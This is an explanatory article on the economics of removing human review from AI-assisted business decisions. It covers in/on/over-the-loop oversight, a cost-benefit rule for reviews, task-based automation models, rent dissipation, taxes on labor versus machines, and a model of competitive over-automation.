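# Why firms take humans out of decision loops, and how fast

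## What does it mean to take a human out of a decision loop?

A decision loop is the series of steps by which an organisation assesses a case, decides it, acts on the decision and corrects any mistakes it finds. Banks use decision loops to make loans, hospitals to read scans, and shops to handle refunds. For most of the history of business, people did every step, sometimes using a rulebook or a spreadsheet. Firms now give some of the steps to artificial intelligence (AI), and in some cases no employee looks at the result before it affects a customer. Economists weigh what a firm saves against what it risks when a person stops checking. Researchers in AI safety also worry because people can correct a machine only while someone is still in a position to notice that it has gone wrong.

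The phrase "human in the loop" is older than current systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three fields. In aviation, it means an operator who must prevent unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, someone who must authorise a consequential act; and in machine learning, a person whose corrections help train the model. People still use all three senses when they talk about office software, which is one reason the phrase is ambiguous. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, find a typical definition, which asks for human input "at some level", too vague to mean anything in practice. They also point out that in everyday English a colleague who wants to be kept in the loop wants information, and usually does not expect to act on it.

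### One insurance claim, from full handling to no review

Suppose a pipe bursts in a flat and the owner claims $600 from a home insurer. In the oldest arrangement, a claims handler reads the form, looks at the photographs, checks the policy wording, and pays or refuses the claim. If the owner complains, the handler or a colleague reopens the file.

Suppose the insurer buys an AI system that estimates the repair cost and the chance that the claim is false. The handler reads the estimates but still makes the decision. Economists call this augmentation, where AI helps a person do the task, as opposed to automation, where AI does the task instead of the person.

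The insurer next has the system draft the whole decision, and nothing goes out until the handler clicks "approve". The handler is a human in the loop in the strict sense, a person who approves each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which defines the terms by cause and effect, compares this person to a gate, because the process produces no decision without the handler's contribution.

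Later the system starts to send out decisions without waiting for approval. The handler watches a screen that flags odd cases and can stop or reverse any decision. The human is now "on the loop", a position Baum and Laux call a switch. The two arrangements can look the same while the handler is at the desk, but when the handler goes to lunch, claims that would have piled up behind a gate now go out. Baum and Laux complain that an influential older scale of automation puts "acts if the human approves" and "acts unless the human vetoes in time" on neighbouring rungs, as though the second were only slightly more automatic.

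At the final stage, nobody looks at individual claims. A manager sets the rules, such as the fraud estimate above which the system refuses to pay, and reads the monthly totals of payments and complaints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall results. The paper says each of these positions fails in its own way: case-by-case approval becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people monitoring the system become less vigilant, and a review of totals finds harm to an individual late. If the manager also stops reading the totals, the only reviews left are those that claimants can force by complaining.

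Not everyone keeps to this division. The *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) from PDPC, Singapore's data-protection regulator, uses "over the loop" for a supervisory role that others would call "on the loop". Baum and Laux count periodic audits, and preset limits that someone can later revise, as forms of on-the-loop control. A reader who sees one of these labels in a company's brochure can clarify it by asking what happens to a case when the person does nothing.

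Many systems mix these arrangements. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, gives the example of software that needs human approval only for critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. Under such a rule, the software would pay the $600 claim automatically but hold a $60,000 claim until a person approved it. Other firms use selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases where its confidence is high and people decide the rest.

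### Adopting AI, delegating to it, dropping review

"Using AI" can refer to several different choices. An insurer adopts AI when it uses the technology anywhere in the loop. It delegates when it lets AI carry out a step, up to and including the decision. It drops review when people no longer check the result. An insurer that uses AI just to sort its post has adopted AI but has not delegated any claims decisions. If AI drafts every decision and handlers actually check every draft, the insurer has delegated a great deal without dropping review. An insurer can also drop review without using AI, by no longer checking the small payments its clerks make. A firm's report that it uses AI is therefore not evidence of who approves which decisions.

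Delegation also varies in more than one dimension. IMDA's framework for AI agents, systems that plan and take several steps towards a goal with some independence, separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow it to do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides the way to do it). A claims agent that can read files but cannot touch the payment system has a small action-space, however freely it plans. One that can release money but must follow a fixed procedure has a larger action-space and less autonomy, and an insurer might reasonably fear it more. IMDA treats human involvement as part of autonomy and lists four levels, from a person reviewing and approving every action to the agent finishing its task without approval, after which someone may audit it. IMDA also concedes that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, so a firm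 with many agents has to choose which reviews to keep.

### Prediction and judgment

Letting a machine estimate how likely a claim is to be fraudulent is different from letting it decide the claim. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the standard economic account of the difference. It defines prediction as using the information one has to produce information one lacks, such as the probability that a claim is false, and judgment as working out how much each possible outcome matters. In the paper's notation, a decision-maker chooses an action x to maximize the expected value of the payoff u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world. A prediction sharpens the probabilities of the different values of θ, but someone still has to work out the function u, which takes time and effort.

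Their example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card transaction. If the bank knew for certain whether the transaction was fraudulent, the choice would be easy. When it is unsure, it must also know the costs of declining an honest transaction and of approving a fraudulent one.

The burst pipe claim works the same way. Say the system puts the chance that the claim is false at 10%. Paying a false claim loses $600, so the expected cost of paying is $60. If the insurer thinks that refusing an honest claimant costs it $200, the expected cost of refusing is 0.9 × $200 = $180, and it should pay. If it thinks that cost is $50, the expected cost of refusing is $45, and it should refuse, even though the prediction is the same. An insurer that lets the system settle such claims has therefore set a dollar value on wronging an honest customer, whether or not anyone there deliberately chose it.

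*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) notes that generative AI also reduces the effort of producing plausible documents. A well-written draft refusal combines an estimate, a weighing of outcomes and an argument for the result, so the handler has to separate them to check any of them.

The boundary is not fixed either. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that every time a person overrides the machine, the override becomes data. With enough overrides, the machine can predict what the person would have done, and prediction replaces judgment at the margin. They expect some obstacles, because rare events leave too few examples, people withhold private information, and workers have a reason to sabotage the training of their own replacement. But if a firm keeps people only for their judgment, their corrections may gradually train the system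 to replace them.

### Nominal and effective oversight

A person can hold the right to decide and hardly use it. The same 2018 paper borrows from organisational economics the distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is effective control over what happens. In its model, a decision-maker has limited attention and judges each kind of case less well the more kinds there are to watch. The person does best by concentrating on the cases where judgment is worth most and following the machine's prediction in the others, including some in which human input would have led to a better decision. The person keeps formal authority over every case. The machine gains real authority because attention is scarce and the person uses it sensibly, not because anyone is lazy or deceived.

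Oversight is nominal when a person formally signs off, and effective when that person can detect errors, has the authority to change the outcome, and does so. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Suppose the insurer's system mistakes a burst pipe for a slow leak, which the policy excludes. The handler would have to notice the mistake, see that it will lead to an unjust refusal, decide to override the system, and change the letter before it goes out. A handler who never opens the photographs fails at monitoring, while one who spots the mistake may well fail to intervene if correcting it requires a manager's permission and there are forty more files to clear by five o'clock.

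The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not capture any of this. According to Baum and Laux, someone who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without genuine judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. A well-prepared person on the loop may protect claimants better. Tony Bader, a technology executive, argues in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) that a signature shows who was accountable for a decision, but if the AI ranked the options, summarised the evidence and set the default, much of the choosing took place before anyone signed.

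### When does a review pay for itself?

The insurer's choice about the handler's check comes down, in its simplest form, to a comparison of two amounts of money. The rule that follows, and every figure in it, is an illustration and not an estimate from any source. Review pays when

p·d·L > c

where p is the AI's error rate, d the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error, L the firm's loss from an uncaught error, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. The left-hand side is the loss that an average review prevents.

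Suppose each error is a wrongful refusal that costs the insurer $200 (L) in complaints, rework and lost business, after subtracting what it saves by not paying. A review costs $3 (c). Reviewers often miss errors, so assume they catch half of them (d = 0.5). If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a review prevents an average loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5, which is more than it costs. At an error rate of 2%, it prevents only $2, so it isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is c/(d·L), or 3%.

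Suppose each wrongful refusal also costs people outside the firm $800, because the owner goes without the money and the neighbour downstairs gets a damp ceiling. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the firm does not count. The full loss from an error is then $1,000, so the same review is worth five times as much to society as to the insurer.

| AI error rate | Worth of a review to the firm | Worth to society | Cost of a review |
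|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $25 | $3 |
| 3% | $3 | $15 | $3 |
| 2% | $2 | $10 | $3 |
| 0.6% | $0.60 | $3 | $3 |

At a 2% error rate, the insurer drops a check that costs $3 and is worth $10 to society. At every error rate between 0.6% and 3%, it drops a check that is worth more to society than it costs. This can happen even if the insurer is careful and the AI system is good, because the check costs the insurer more than it saves the insurer.

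Under the same rule, nominal oversight can cost more than it saves. If the reviewer catches only one error in ten, a check at the 5% error rate prevents $1 of loss and still costs $3. A firm might still keep the check because a regulation requires a signature or because it wants someone to blame, but the check does very little for claimants.

Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. First, reviewers sometimes overturn correct decisions. If the handler wrongly reverses one correct decision in a hundred, at $200 each, and the AI's error rate is 2%, those reversals cost $1.96 per review, almost the whole $2 benefit. Second, errors can spread, which makes review more valuable. Darapaneni and colleagues have a related model in which review catches every error. If errors don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds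 the cost of a review, and otherwise to review none. If one unreviewed error can lead to another, the cheapest policy may be to review only some actions. For example, when expected harm is four fifths of the review cost, the firm would review nothing if errors didn't spread, but at the rate of spread the model assumes, it leaves only about 8% of actions unreviewed. These numbers are also illustrative, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated the quantities behind them.

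All four terms in the inequality can change. Developers lower p when they improve a model, but p can rise again when the cases change, as when a flood brings in claims unlike any the system has handled. The catch rate d depends on the reviewer's skill, time and freedom to disagree, and on whether the AI's mistakes are the kind a person can see. L rises when courts and regulators make the firm pay for harm to outsiders, and when customers leave. It is lower for a firm that can easily reverse a mistake. Much of c is verification cost, the cost of having a person check whether the AI's output is right. Better checking tools reduce c, while longer and more technical outputs, impatient customers and higher wages for reviewers raise it. Saving on wages is also a motive for automation in its own right.

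## Why do firms automate work when productivity barely rises?

An insurer that stops paying a person to check claims saves the wage, even if its decisions get no better. Economists distinguish this kind of private saving from a rise in productivity, which means more output from the same labor, equipment and materials. The two usually go together, but they diverge when a firm has to pay more for labor than that labor could produce elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, the economists whose model frames most of this debate, think the two have diverged a great deal since 1980.

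### How a firm assigns a task

Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, bookkeeping, transport and sales. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, model all production as a collection of such tasks, each of which a firm gives either to labor or to capital, meaning machines and software. The firm picks whichever is cheaper. If a worker earns w an hour and completes a units of the task in that hour, each unit costs w/a. If a machine costs r an hour and completes b units, each unit costs r/b. The firm automates the task when

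r/b < w/a

Suppose a claims handler earns $30 an hour and settles ten small claims an hour, so each one costs the firm $3 in wages. The firm will switch to software that settles claims equally well whether it costs $2.90 or ten cents a claim. Someone who sees that the firm has automated can infer that the software was cheaper, but not by how much.

Acemoglu and Restrepo line the tasks up in order, starting with those where machines have the greatest advantage over people and ending with those where people have the greatest advantage over machines. Firms automate every task up to a cut-off, I. The line has length one and runs from N − 1 to N, so people do the tasks between I and N. In the simplest case, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the fraction of income that goes to labor is

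labor share = N − I

Total pay equals output times the labor share. If the share is 0.6 and an invention moves the cut-off up by 0.1, the share falls to 0.5. This is the displacement effect. The invention also makes production cheaper, so output grows, and some of that growth adds to demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. Automation always lowers the labor share in the model, but total pay can rise or fall depending on which effect is larger.

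With only the first two forces, people would have run out of work by now, so the model includes a third, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. This is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines, which raises N and with it the labor share. New tasks in the nineteenth century employed machinists, engineers and railway conductors, and computers later created work in programming and security. They report that about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 took place in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

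Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for the United States suggest that the balance between displacement and reinstatement has shifted. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labor by 0.48% a year and reinstatement added back 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement rose to 0.70% a year and reinstatement fell to 0.35%. They measure both effects indirectly, by taking the change in each industry's labor share, subtracting what changes in wages and machine prices can explain, and attributing the rest to automation or new tasks. The method assumes competitive markets, so if firms in an industry gained the power to charge more, it would attribute the resulting fall in the labor share to automation.

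### So-so automation in numbers

Suppose a firm has costs of $100 million a year, of which $60 million is pay. It automates tasks that account for $10 million of the pay, and the machines do them for $9.5 million, a saving of 5%. Total costs fall by $500,000, so productivity rises by about 0.5%. The workers who did those tasks lose the whole $10 million. To bring total pay back to $60 million, the firm would have to expand its output and the remaining $50 million of pay by a fifth, but a price cut of 0.5% will not bring in enough customers for that.

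If the machines did the same tasks for $1 million, the displaced workers would lose the same amount. But costs would fall by 9%, and customers and owners would have $9 million more to spend, some of it on other people's labor.

Acemoglu and Restrepo call the first sort of machine a "so-so technology", one good enough for a firm to adopt but that makes nobody much richer. They think such technologies threaten wages and employment more than brilliant ones do, because they displace workers without raising productivity enough to make up for it. So-so automation is most likely where workers do the task well for their wages and the machine is only slightly more cost-effective. Their example is automated customer service, which has replaced many human agents and which customers generally consider poor. They suggest that wages may also be why automation seems to have done labor less harm in Germany,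 Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging and workers are scarce, than in the United States.

Most managers would automate to save $500,000, so small gains need no special explanation. It is harder to establish that firms also automate when the gain to the economy is zero or negative.

### When the wage exceeds the worker's alternative

Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. The extra $10 is a worker rent. A machine that does the same work costs $25 an hour, so the firm installs it and saves $5. The worker takes the $20 job and loses $10. Together, the firm and the worker are $5 an hour worse off. The economy has used $25 worth of equipment to free a worker who then produces only $20 worth of something else.

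The firm is acting rationally when it compares $25 with $30, because $30 is what it must pay. To maximise output, it would have to compare $25 with $20. Any machine that costs between $20 and $30 an hour is therefore profitable to install but makes the economy poorer.

Workers may earn rents because a union bargains for higher pay or a licensing rule keeps competitors out. An employer that cannot easily watch its staff may also pay more than the going rate so that they have something to lose by slacking. Extra pay for scarce skills, or for dangerous or unpleasant work, is not a rent in this sense. A firm that automates a dangerous job to avoid paying extra for the danger saves society a real cost.

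The person who checks an AI's decisions may also earn a rent. In the earlier insurance example, a review cost $3, which fits a handler who earns $30 an hour and checks ten claims in that time. If the handler could earn only $20 an hour elsewhere, each review uses $2 worth of labor. If the AI errs in 2.5% of cases, and the reviewer still catches half the errors and each error still costs the insurer $200, a review prevents an average of $2.50 of loss. That is more than the $2 of labor it uses, but the insurer drops the review because it pays $3 for it. The rent is therefore a reason why a firm may drop review too early, separate from any harm to claimants, which this calculation leaves out.

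Firms sometimes automate to avoid paying rents to workers. In a 2023 talk also titled *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo gave the example of nineteenth-century canneries, where the specialised tinsmiths who sealed the cans had strong bargaining power. James Cox developed a mechanical capper to solve this problem, one that unorganised workers who earned no rents could operate. After about 1870 it replaced some of the tinsmiths, even though it was less productive.

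### Estimating the loss, 1980 to 2016

The cannery machine is a single case, but Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) try to measure the effect of rents across the whole United States economy in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. In their model, firms adopt new machines disproportionately in the tasks that pay rents, because replacing a worker there saves the most, even if inventors ignore rents when they produce the machines. Workers then end up in jobs that pay a smaller premium over what they could earn elsewhere, a process called rent dissipation.

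They divide US workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the US, and follow each group's wages from 1980 to 2016. To estimate what share of its tasks each group lost, they first estimate how much of the fall in labor share in each of 49 industries is associated with the spread of industrial robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They then assign each industry's loss to groups according to who did its routine work in 1980. On this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale lost 15–20% of their tasks, while groups with postgraduate degrees lost few.

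Payroll records don't list rents, so Acemoglu and Restrepo infer them. Their first method compares workers within each group. If workers at the bottom of a group earn no rents, their wages should fall only because demand for the whole group has fallen. Better-paid members of the group should lose this much plus whatever rents their old jobs paid. The data fit this pattern. Where a group lost ten percentage points more of its tasks, wages in its lower part fell by about 16%, and wages between roughly the 70th and 90th percentiles fell by 25–30%. At the very top, wages fell by about as much as at the bottom, as the model predicts if some of the best-paid tasks could not be automated.

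The second method is to look at which jobs people moved out of. This requires an independent sign that a job pays a rent, and Acemoglu and Restrepo use several. These include how much more an industry and occupation paid in 1980 than the same kind of worker earned on average, and how much pay workers lost after a layoff. They also use quit rates, reasoning that people seldom leave a job that pays well above their alternatives, but have no such reason to stay when the extra pay only makes up for bad conditions.

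| How they inferred the rent | Rent in automated jobs, relative to the group's average |
|---|---|
| Extra wage losses higher up within each group | 37% |
| The same, after removing pay differences linked to job quality | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Wage losses after layoffs | 20% |
| Rate of quitting for another job | 28% |
| Rate of quitting into unemployment | 45% |

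They settle on 35%. The estimates vary widely, but each method could fail for a different reason, and their results all go in the same direction. The layoff figure is perhaps the hardest to interpret, because a laid-off worker may also lose pay for skills that only the old employer could use.

With these estimates in the full model, automation accounts for 52% of the growth in wage inequality between groups. Ordinary displacement makes up 42 percentage points of this and rent dissipation the other 10. Rent dissipation is thus about a fifth of automation's contribution. (Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, an MIT News article about the paper, mistakenly reports it as a fifth of the whole increase.) In the model, automation lowered real wages for men without a college degree by 2.4% ignoring rents and by 8% including them.

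Automation made production cheaper, which raised total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by 3% over the 36 years. But it also moved workers out of high-rent jobs, which offset 2.7 points, or 90%, of that gain. If rents were 20% instead of 35%, the offset would be 60%. Automation's net contribution was between 0.3% and 1.3%, in a period when US total factor productivity rose by about 30%. Almost all of that growth came from other kinds of progress, such as new products and better tools for people who kept their tasks.

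How far should one trust the 60–90% range? A simplified version of the paper's formula, which ignores the knock-on effects as displaced workers compete for other groups' tasks, makes it easier to see where the range comes from. The fraction of the gain that rent dissipation cancels is

ρ / ((1 + ρ) · π)

where ρ is the rent in automated jobs and π is the proportion by which automation cuts the cost of a task. With ρ at 0.35 and π at 0.30, the fraction is 86%. With ρ at 0.20, it is 56%. Both are close to the full results. But Acemoglu and Restrepo did not estimate π for most of the economy. The 30% comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and they apply it to every industry because they lack data on the other technologies. If the true saving was 50%, the same rents would cancel about half the gain. If it was 15%, automation made the country less productive.

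They also assume that firms automated only routine tasks, that within an industry every group lost its routine tasks at the same rate, and that rents are rigid. If the worker in the example could keep the job by accepting $24 an hour, the firm would not buy the $25 machine and there would be no waste. They have some evidence that rents are rigid. Their estimates of rents are about the same size whether they track wages or moves between jobs, which suggests that most workers who lost rents did so by losing the job rather than by taking a pay cut in it.

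The data end in 2016, before generative AI, and concern welding robots and clerical software, so they don't directly measure what happens when software drafts contracts or assesses claims. Acemoglu and Restrepo find suggestive but inconclusive signs that rent dissipation weakened over the period, which would make sense if firms automated the highest-rent routine tasks first. AI can do professional work that earlier software could not, some of it protected by licensing rules, so firms may find new rents to save there.

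### Taxes on pay and on machines

Governments can open the same kind of gap between what a worker costs and what the worker gives up. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that US taxes take 25.5% of what an employer spends on labor, or 33.5% counting the public benefits that people lose when they take a job. At the lower rate, an employer spends about $134 for every $100 of value to the worker. The tax on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. The labor tax applies to all of a worker's pay, while the capital tax applies only to a machine's return after subtracting depreciation.

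The optimal tax rates in their model are 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Under those rates, employment would be 4% higher and firms would automate about 4% fewer tasks. Taxing only automation would also raise employment. Firms automate up to the point where a machine and a worker cost the same, so the last few tasks they automate save almost nothing but still displace workers. A tax of about 10% on automation would stop firms from automating tasks where they save less than that. In the model, this would raise employment by 1.1% and reduce output only slightly.

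The 5% rate depended on a rule that let firms deduct the full price of equipment in the year they bought it. Congress had scheduled the rule to phase out from 2023, and the gap narrowed for a while. The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored the full deduction, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) describes the law's changes to investment taxation as largely an extension or restoration of what Congress enacted in 2017. For equipment, the law mostly brings back the treatment that worried Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo.

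Michel argues in *The "Windfall" Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point* that immediate deduction merely lets a firm deduct an expense when it incurs it. Firms already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so on this view the 2025 law puts machines and wages on an equal footing. This is fair as a description of the firm's own tax bill, but payroll and income taxes still fall on the wage and have no counterpart on the machine. The 2025 change also does more for companies that buy servers and robots than for an insurer that rents an AI claims system by the month, because the insurer could already deduct the fee at once under the old rules. By replacing a claims handler, the insurer instead avoids the tax on the handler's pay.

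ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, argued that a related MIT report was wrong about the relative taxes on labor and machinery, and that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree about the remedy. When their model includes both an automation tax and a change in the general tax on capital, the best combination has a lower capital tax, because improving machines in tasks that are already automated displaces nobody. A tax office that tried this would have to distinguish machines that replace workers from those that replace older machines, which would be difficult with general-purpose software.

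The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* raises a second objection in an aside, that the so-so account omits what people do after they leave the checkout. The rent calculation includes the $20 an hour that the displaced worker goes on to produce, and it shows a loss only because the machine costs more than that. The objection would be serious if the calculation counted the worker's whole wage as a loss to society.

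### Motives that the cost comparison leaves out

Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* reports an interview in which Acemoglu gave further reasons why firms buy mediocre automation. Shops with self-checkout shift work to customers, who scan and bag without pay. Airlines can do something similar with telephone menus because their customers have few alternatives. Other firms believe exaggerated claims about the technology. Acemoglu's example is Tesla, which tried to automate its California car plant fully and suffered delays and malfunctions. Elon Musk later admitted that this had been a mistake. Still other firms accept poor results now because the system gathers data and they expect to be ahead in ten years. These are one economist's opinions, illustrated with examples, and he did not try to measure how common each motive is.

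He also complained that managers' pay depends too much on the share price and that automation has become fashionable. It is plausible, then, that firms automate partly to impress investors, but the interview contains no evidence of this.

There is better evidence that firms want to reduce their staff's bargaining power, or at least its cost. Besides the can-capper example, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that industries with higher rents later automated more. They also cite earlier research finding that plants with higher wages later adopted more automation, though they concede that those plants may have had other reasons to do so. An employer that pays extra because it cannot watch its staff closely has a particular reason to prefer a machine, which requires no extra pay.

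The task model does not treat speed and consistency as separate motives, because a system that answers faster or makes fewer mistakes has a higher b, meaning it is more productive. But productivity statistics can miss these gains. If an insurer starts to settle claims in a minute instead of a week, claimants benefit, but the insurer's measured output per dollar of cost may hardly move. Some automation that looks so-so in the statistics may therefore be better than it looks. The statistics make self-checkout look better than it is, because nobody records the customer's time as a cost.

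### Will AI be so-so too?

Acemoglu and the economist Simon Johnson argue in their book *Power and Progress* that much AI will barely raise productivity. They reason that people are already good at most of what they do and that a lot of their skill is tacit and depends on context, so a firm that merely replaces them with software should not expect impressive results.

In a 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.064% a year. He combined estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within the decade, which gives 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labor costs in such tasks by around 30%. Labor is roughly half of costs, so the total saving on those tasks was about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%, or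 0.66% with less rounding.

Acemoglu's multiplication is sound, but his inputs describe the AI of 2023. The experiments used early chatbots and coding assistants, and current models can do far more, at a lower price for the same work. If, for illustration, AI could affect 40% of tasks, half of those were worth automating, and the saving was 40%, the gain would be 8%, twelve times his forecast. He also left out improvements in tasks that machines already do, because he thought generative AI works on different tasks from earlier software, but fraud detection and robot control now use the same underlying technology as generative AI. He excluded new products, some of which he expected to be manipulative, and effects on science, which he thought unlikely to be large within ten years. His figure is almost certainly too low as a forecast for AI in general, and is best read as an estimate of what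 the first chatbots would save in existing office work.

Joshua Gans, one of the economists behind the distinction between prediction and judgment, makes a different objection. He argues in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?* that a firm has to reorganise a great deal to use AI, so it will adopt AI only where the advance is significant. He points to programmers whose productivity rose by as much as half with an AI assistant. He also doubts that employers take a short-sighted view of what their workers contribute. Specialists had said years earlier that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals kept hiring them.

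Gans's first argument works well against the idea that managers install useless gadgets to save 1%. It works less well against the argument from rents, because the firm weighs the cost of reorganising against its own gain, not the economy's. In the earlier example, the worker earns $30 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. If a machine does the work for $21, the firm saves 30% of the cost of the task, which may well justify a year of upheaval, but the economy still loses a dollar an hour.

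If the machine instead costs $5, the firm saves $25, the worker loses $10, and the economy gains $15. A rent is only part of the wage, while the saving from cheap and capable AI can approach all of it. So if AI keeps getting cheaper and better, the optimists are probably right about productivity, and rent dissipation will cancel a much smaller part of the gain than it did between 1980 and 2016. Displaced workers still lose the same pay. Whether labor as a whole recovers it depends on the productivity effect and on new tasks, which help only if people do them better than AI does.

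A cut-off also remains when AI is cheap. Firms will automate the tasks with large savings and then continue to those with small savings, so the average gain can be large while the gain on the last task automated is very small. In a decision loop, that last task is often the check. An insurer may save a great deal by having AI write the first drafts of its decisions, but removing the handler who reads the drafts may save only $3 a claim, minus the cost of the errors that now get through.

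## Does competition push firms to automate more than suits them?

An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with software keeps everything it saves on their wages. The handlers then spend less on restaurants, clothes and home insurance, but most of that money would have gone to other companies. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model this mismatch and conclude that competing firms automate beyond the point that is best for their own profits, even if they all foresee the result. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, sees this as Marx's idea of coercive competition, in which rivalry makes each firm damage the market they all depend on.

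### Why each firm goes too far

The model has N identical firms selling in one market. Either a worker does a task for a wage w or AI does it equally well for c, so automating the task saves the firm

s = w − c

A displaced worker finds other income that replaces a fraction η of the old wage. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income in this market. Each automated task therefore takes

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

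out of the firms' combined sales. The firms share the market equally, so the one that automated loses only ℓ/N, and its rivals lose the rest.

Fitting AI into existing work also costs money, and each further task costs more than the last. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, integrating the next one costs kα. The firm stops when this cost has used up its gain of s − ℓ/N, which gives

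α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms chose one share together to make their total profit as large as possible, they would count the whole loss of sales:

α = (s − ℓ) / k

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and displaced workers recover 30% of their pay. With w and k both set to 1, s is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The firms as a group would do best to automate 35% of tasks. A monopolist would choose that share because it bears the whole loss of sales. In a market with so many firms that ℓ/N is negligible, each firm automates 70%.

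The same equations give the effect on profits and on workers' income, here for every $100 of wages that the firms paid before automation:

| Number of firms | Share automated | Firms' extra profit | Workers' income, including new jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | $4.59 | $63.25 |
| 7 | 65% | $1.63 | $54.50 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

In the most competitive market, the firms automate but earn the same as before. Their gain is exactly zero only because of the numbers chosen here. If ℓ were any larger, they would earn less than if AI had never arrived.

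Knowing this does not help firms. A firm has no control over its rivals' layoffs or the sales it loses to them, so it decides only whether to automate its own next task. The saving from automating that task, and the firm's share of the resulting lost sales, are the same however much its rivals automate. Each firm therefore does best by automating up to (s − ℓ/N)/k whatever the others do (a dominant strategy), so a promise to hold back would not last.

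The trap is worst with so-so technology. Suppose AI costs 80% of the wage and integration costs nothing. The saving falls to 0.20 a task, but the lost sales are still 0.35. With two firms in the market, each bears half the lost sales from a task it automates, so it gains 0.20 − 0.175 = 0.025 and both firms automate everything. Each ends up 0.15 a task worse off than if neither had automated, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

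### Cheaper AI and better AI

A fall in the price of AI raises s, which increases the share of tasks that competitive firms automate and the jointly best share by the same amount. If AI costs 20% of the wage instead of 30%, competitive firms automate 80% of tasks and the jointly best share is 45%, so the gap is still 35 points.

More productive AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them jointly. If AI completes more work per task than a person, a firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and gains market share. Every firm has this extra reason to automate, so they all expand and nobody's share changes. The jointly best amount of automation does not change either, because total spending in the model depends on workers' incomes and not on how much the firms produce, so extra output only lowers the price.

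That last step is somewhat doubtful. Falk and Tsoukalas measure losses in money, and they concede that this understates the gains from more productive AI, because each dollar then buys more. The point also applies to their basic case, where AI produces just as much as the workers did, so when spending falls, the same goods sell for less. Customers gain part of what the firms lose. The result that firms automate more than suits *them* still holds, but the paper's stronger claim, that the excess is sheer waste, leaves out the value of lower prices to buyers.

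*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, an essay responding to a different forecast of a layoff spiral, argues that falling prices would naturally slow such a spiral because people buy more when things are cheaper. In the Layoff Trap, price cuts never increase spending. The trap would be weaker in a market where they did.

### Six remedies

Falk and Tsoukalas test each policy by whether it changes a firm's calculation about its next task.

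| Remedy | What it does in the model | Does it close the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Raises η, so each layoff costs less in sales | Partly |
| Universal basic income | Adds a fixed sum to spending | No |
| Tax on capital income | Takes the same fraction of profit at any level of automation | No |
| Shares for workers | Sends some profit back to people who spend it in the market | Partly |
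| Bargaining | Firms that sign hold back, but each gains by breaking the agreement | No |
| Automation tax | Charges a firm for the sales its rivals lose | Yes |

Retraining could close the gap entirely if it restored all of displaced workers' pay. If they recovered 65% of their pay instead of 30%, the gap in a very competitive market would halve. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be to subsidize automation. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of pay.

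Giving workers a share of profits does much less. With seven firms, even giving them all the profits would narrow the gap only from 30 points to about 26, and no firm would volunteer to do it. An agreement among four of the seven would halve the gap at those four, to 15 points, while it lasted. Bargaining between a firm and its own staff leaves most of the problem unaddressed, because the lost sales mainly hurt other companies.

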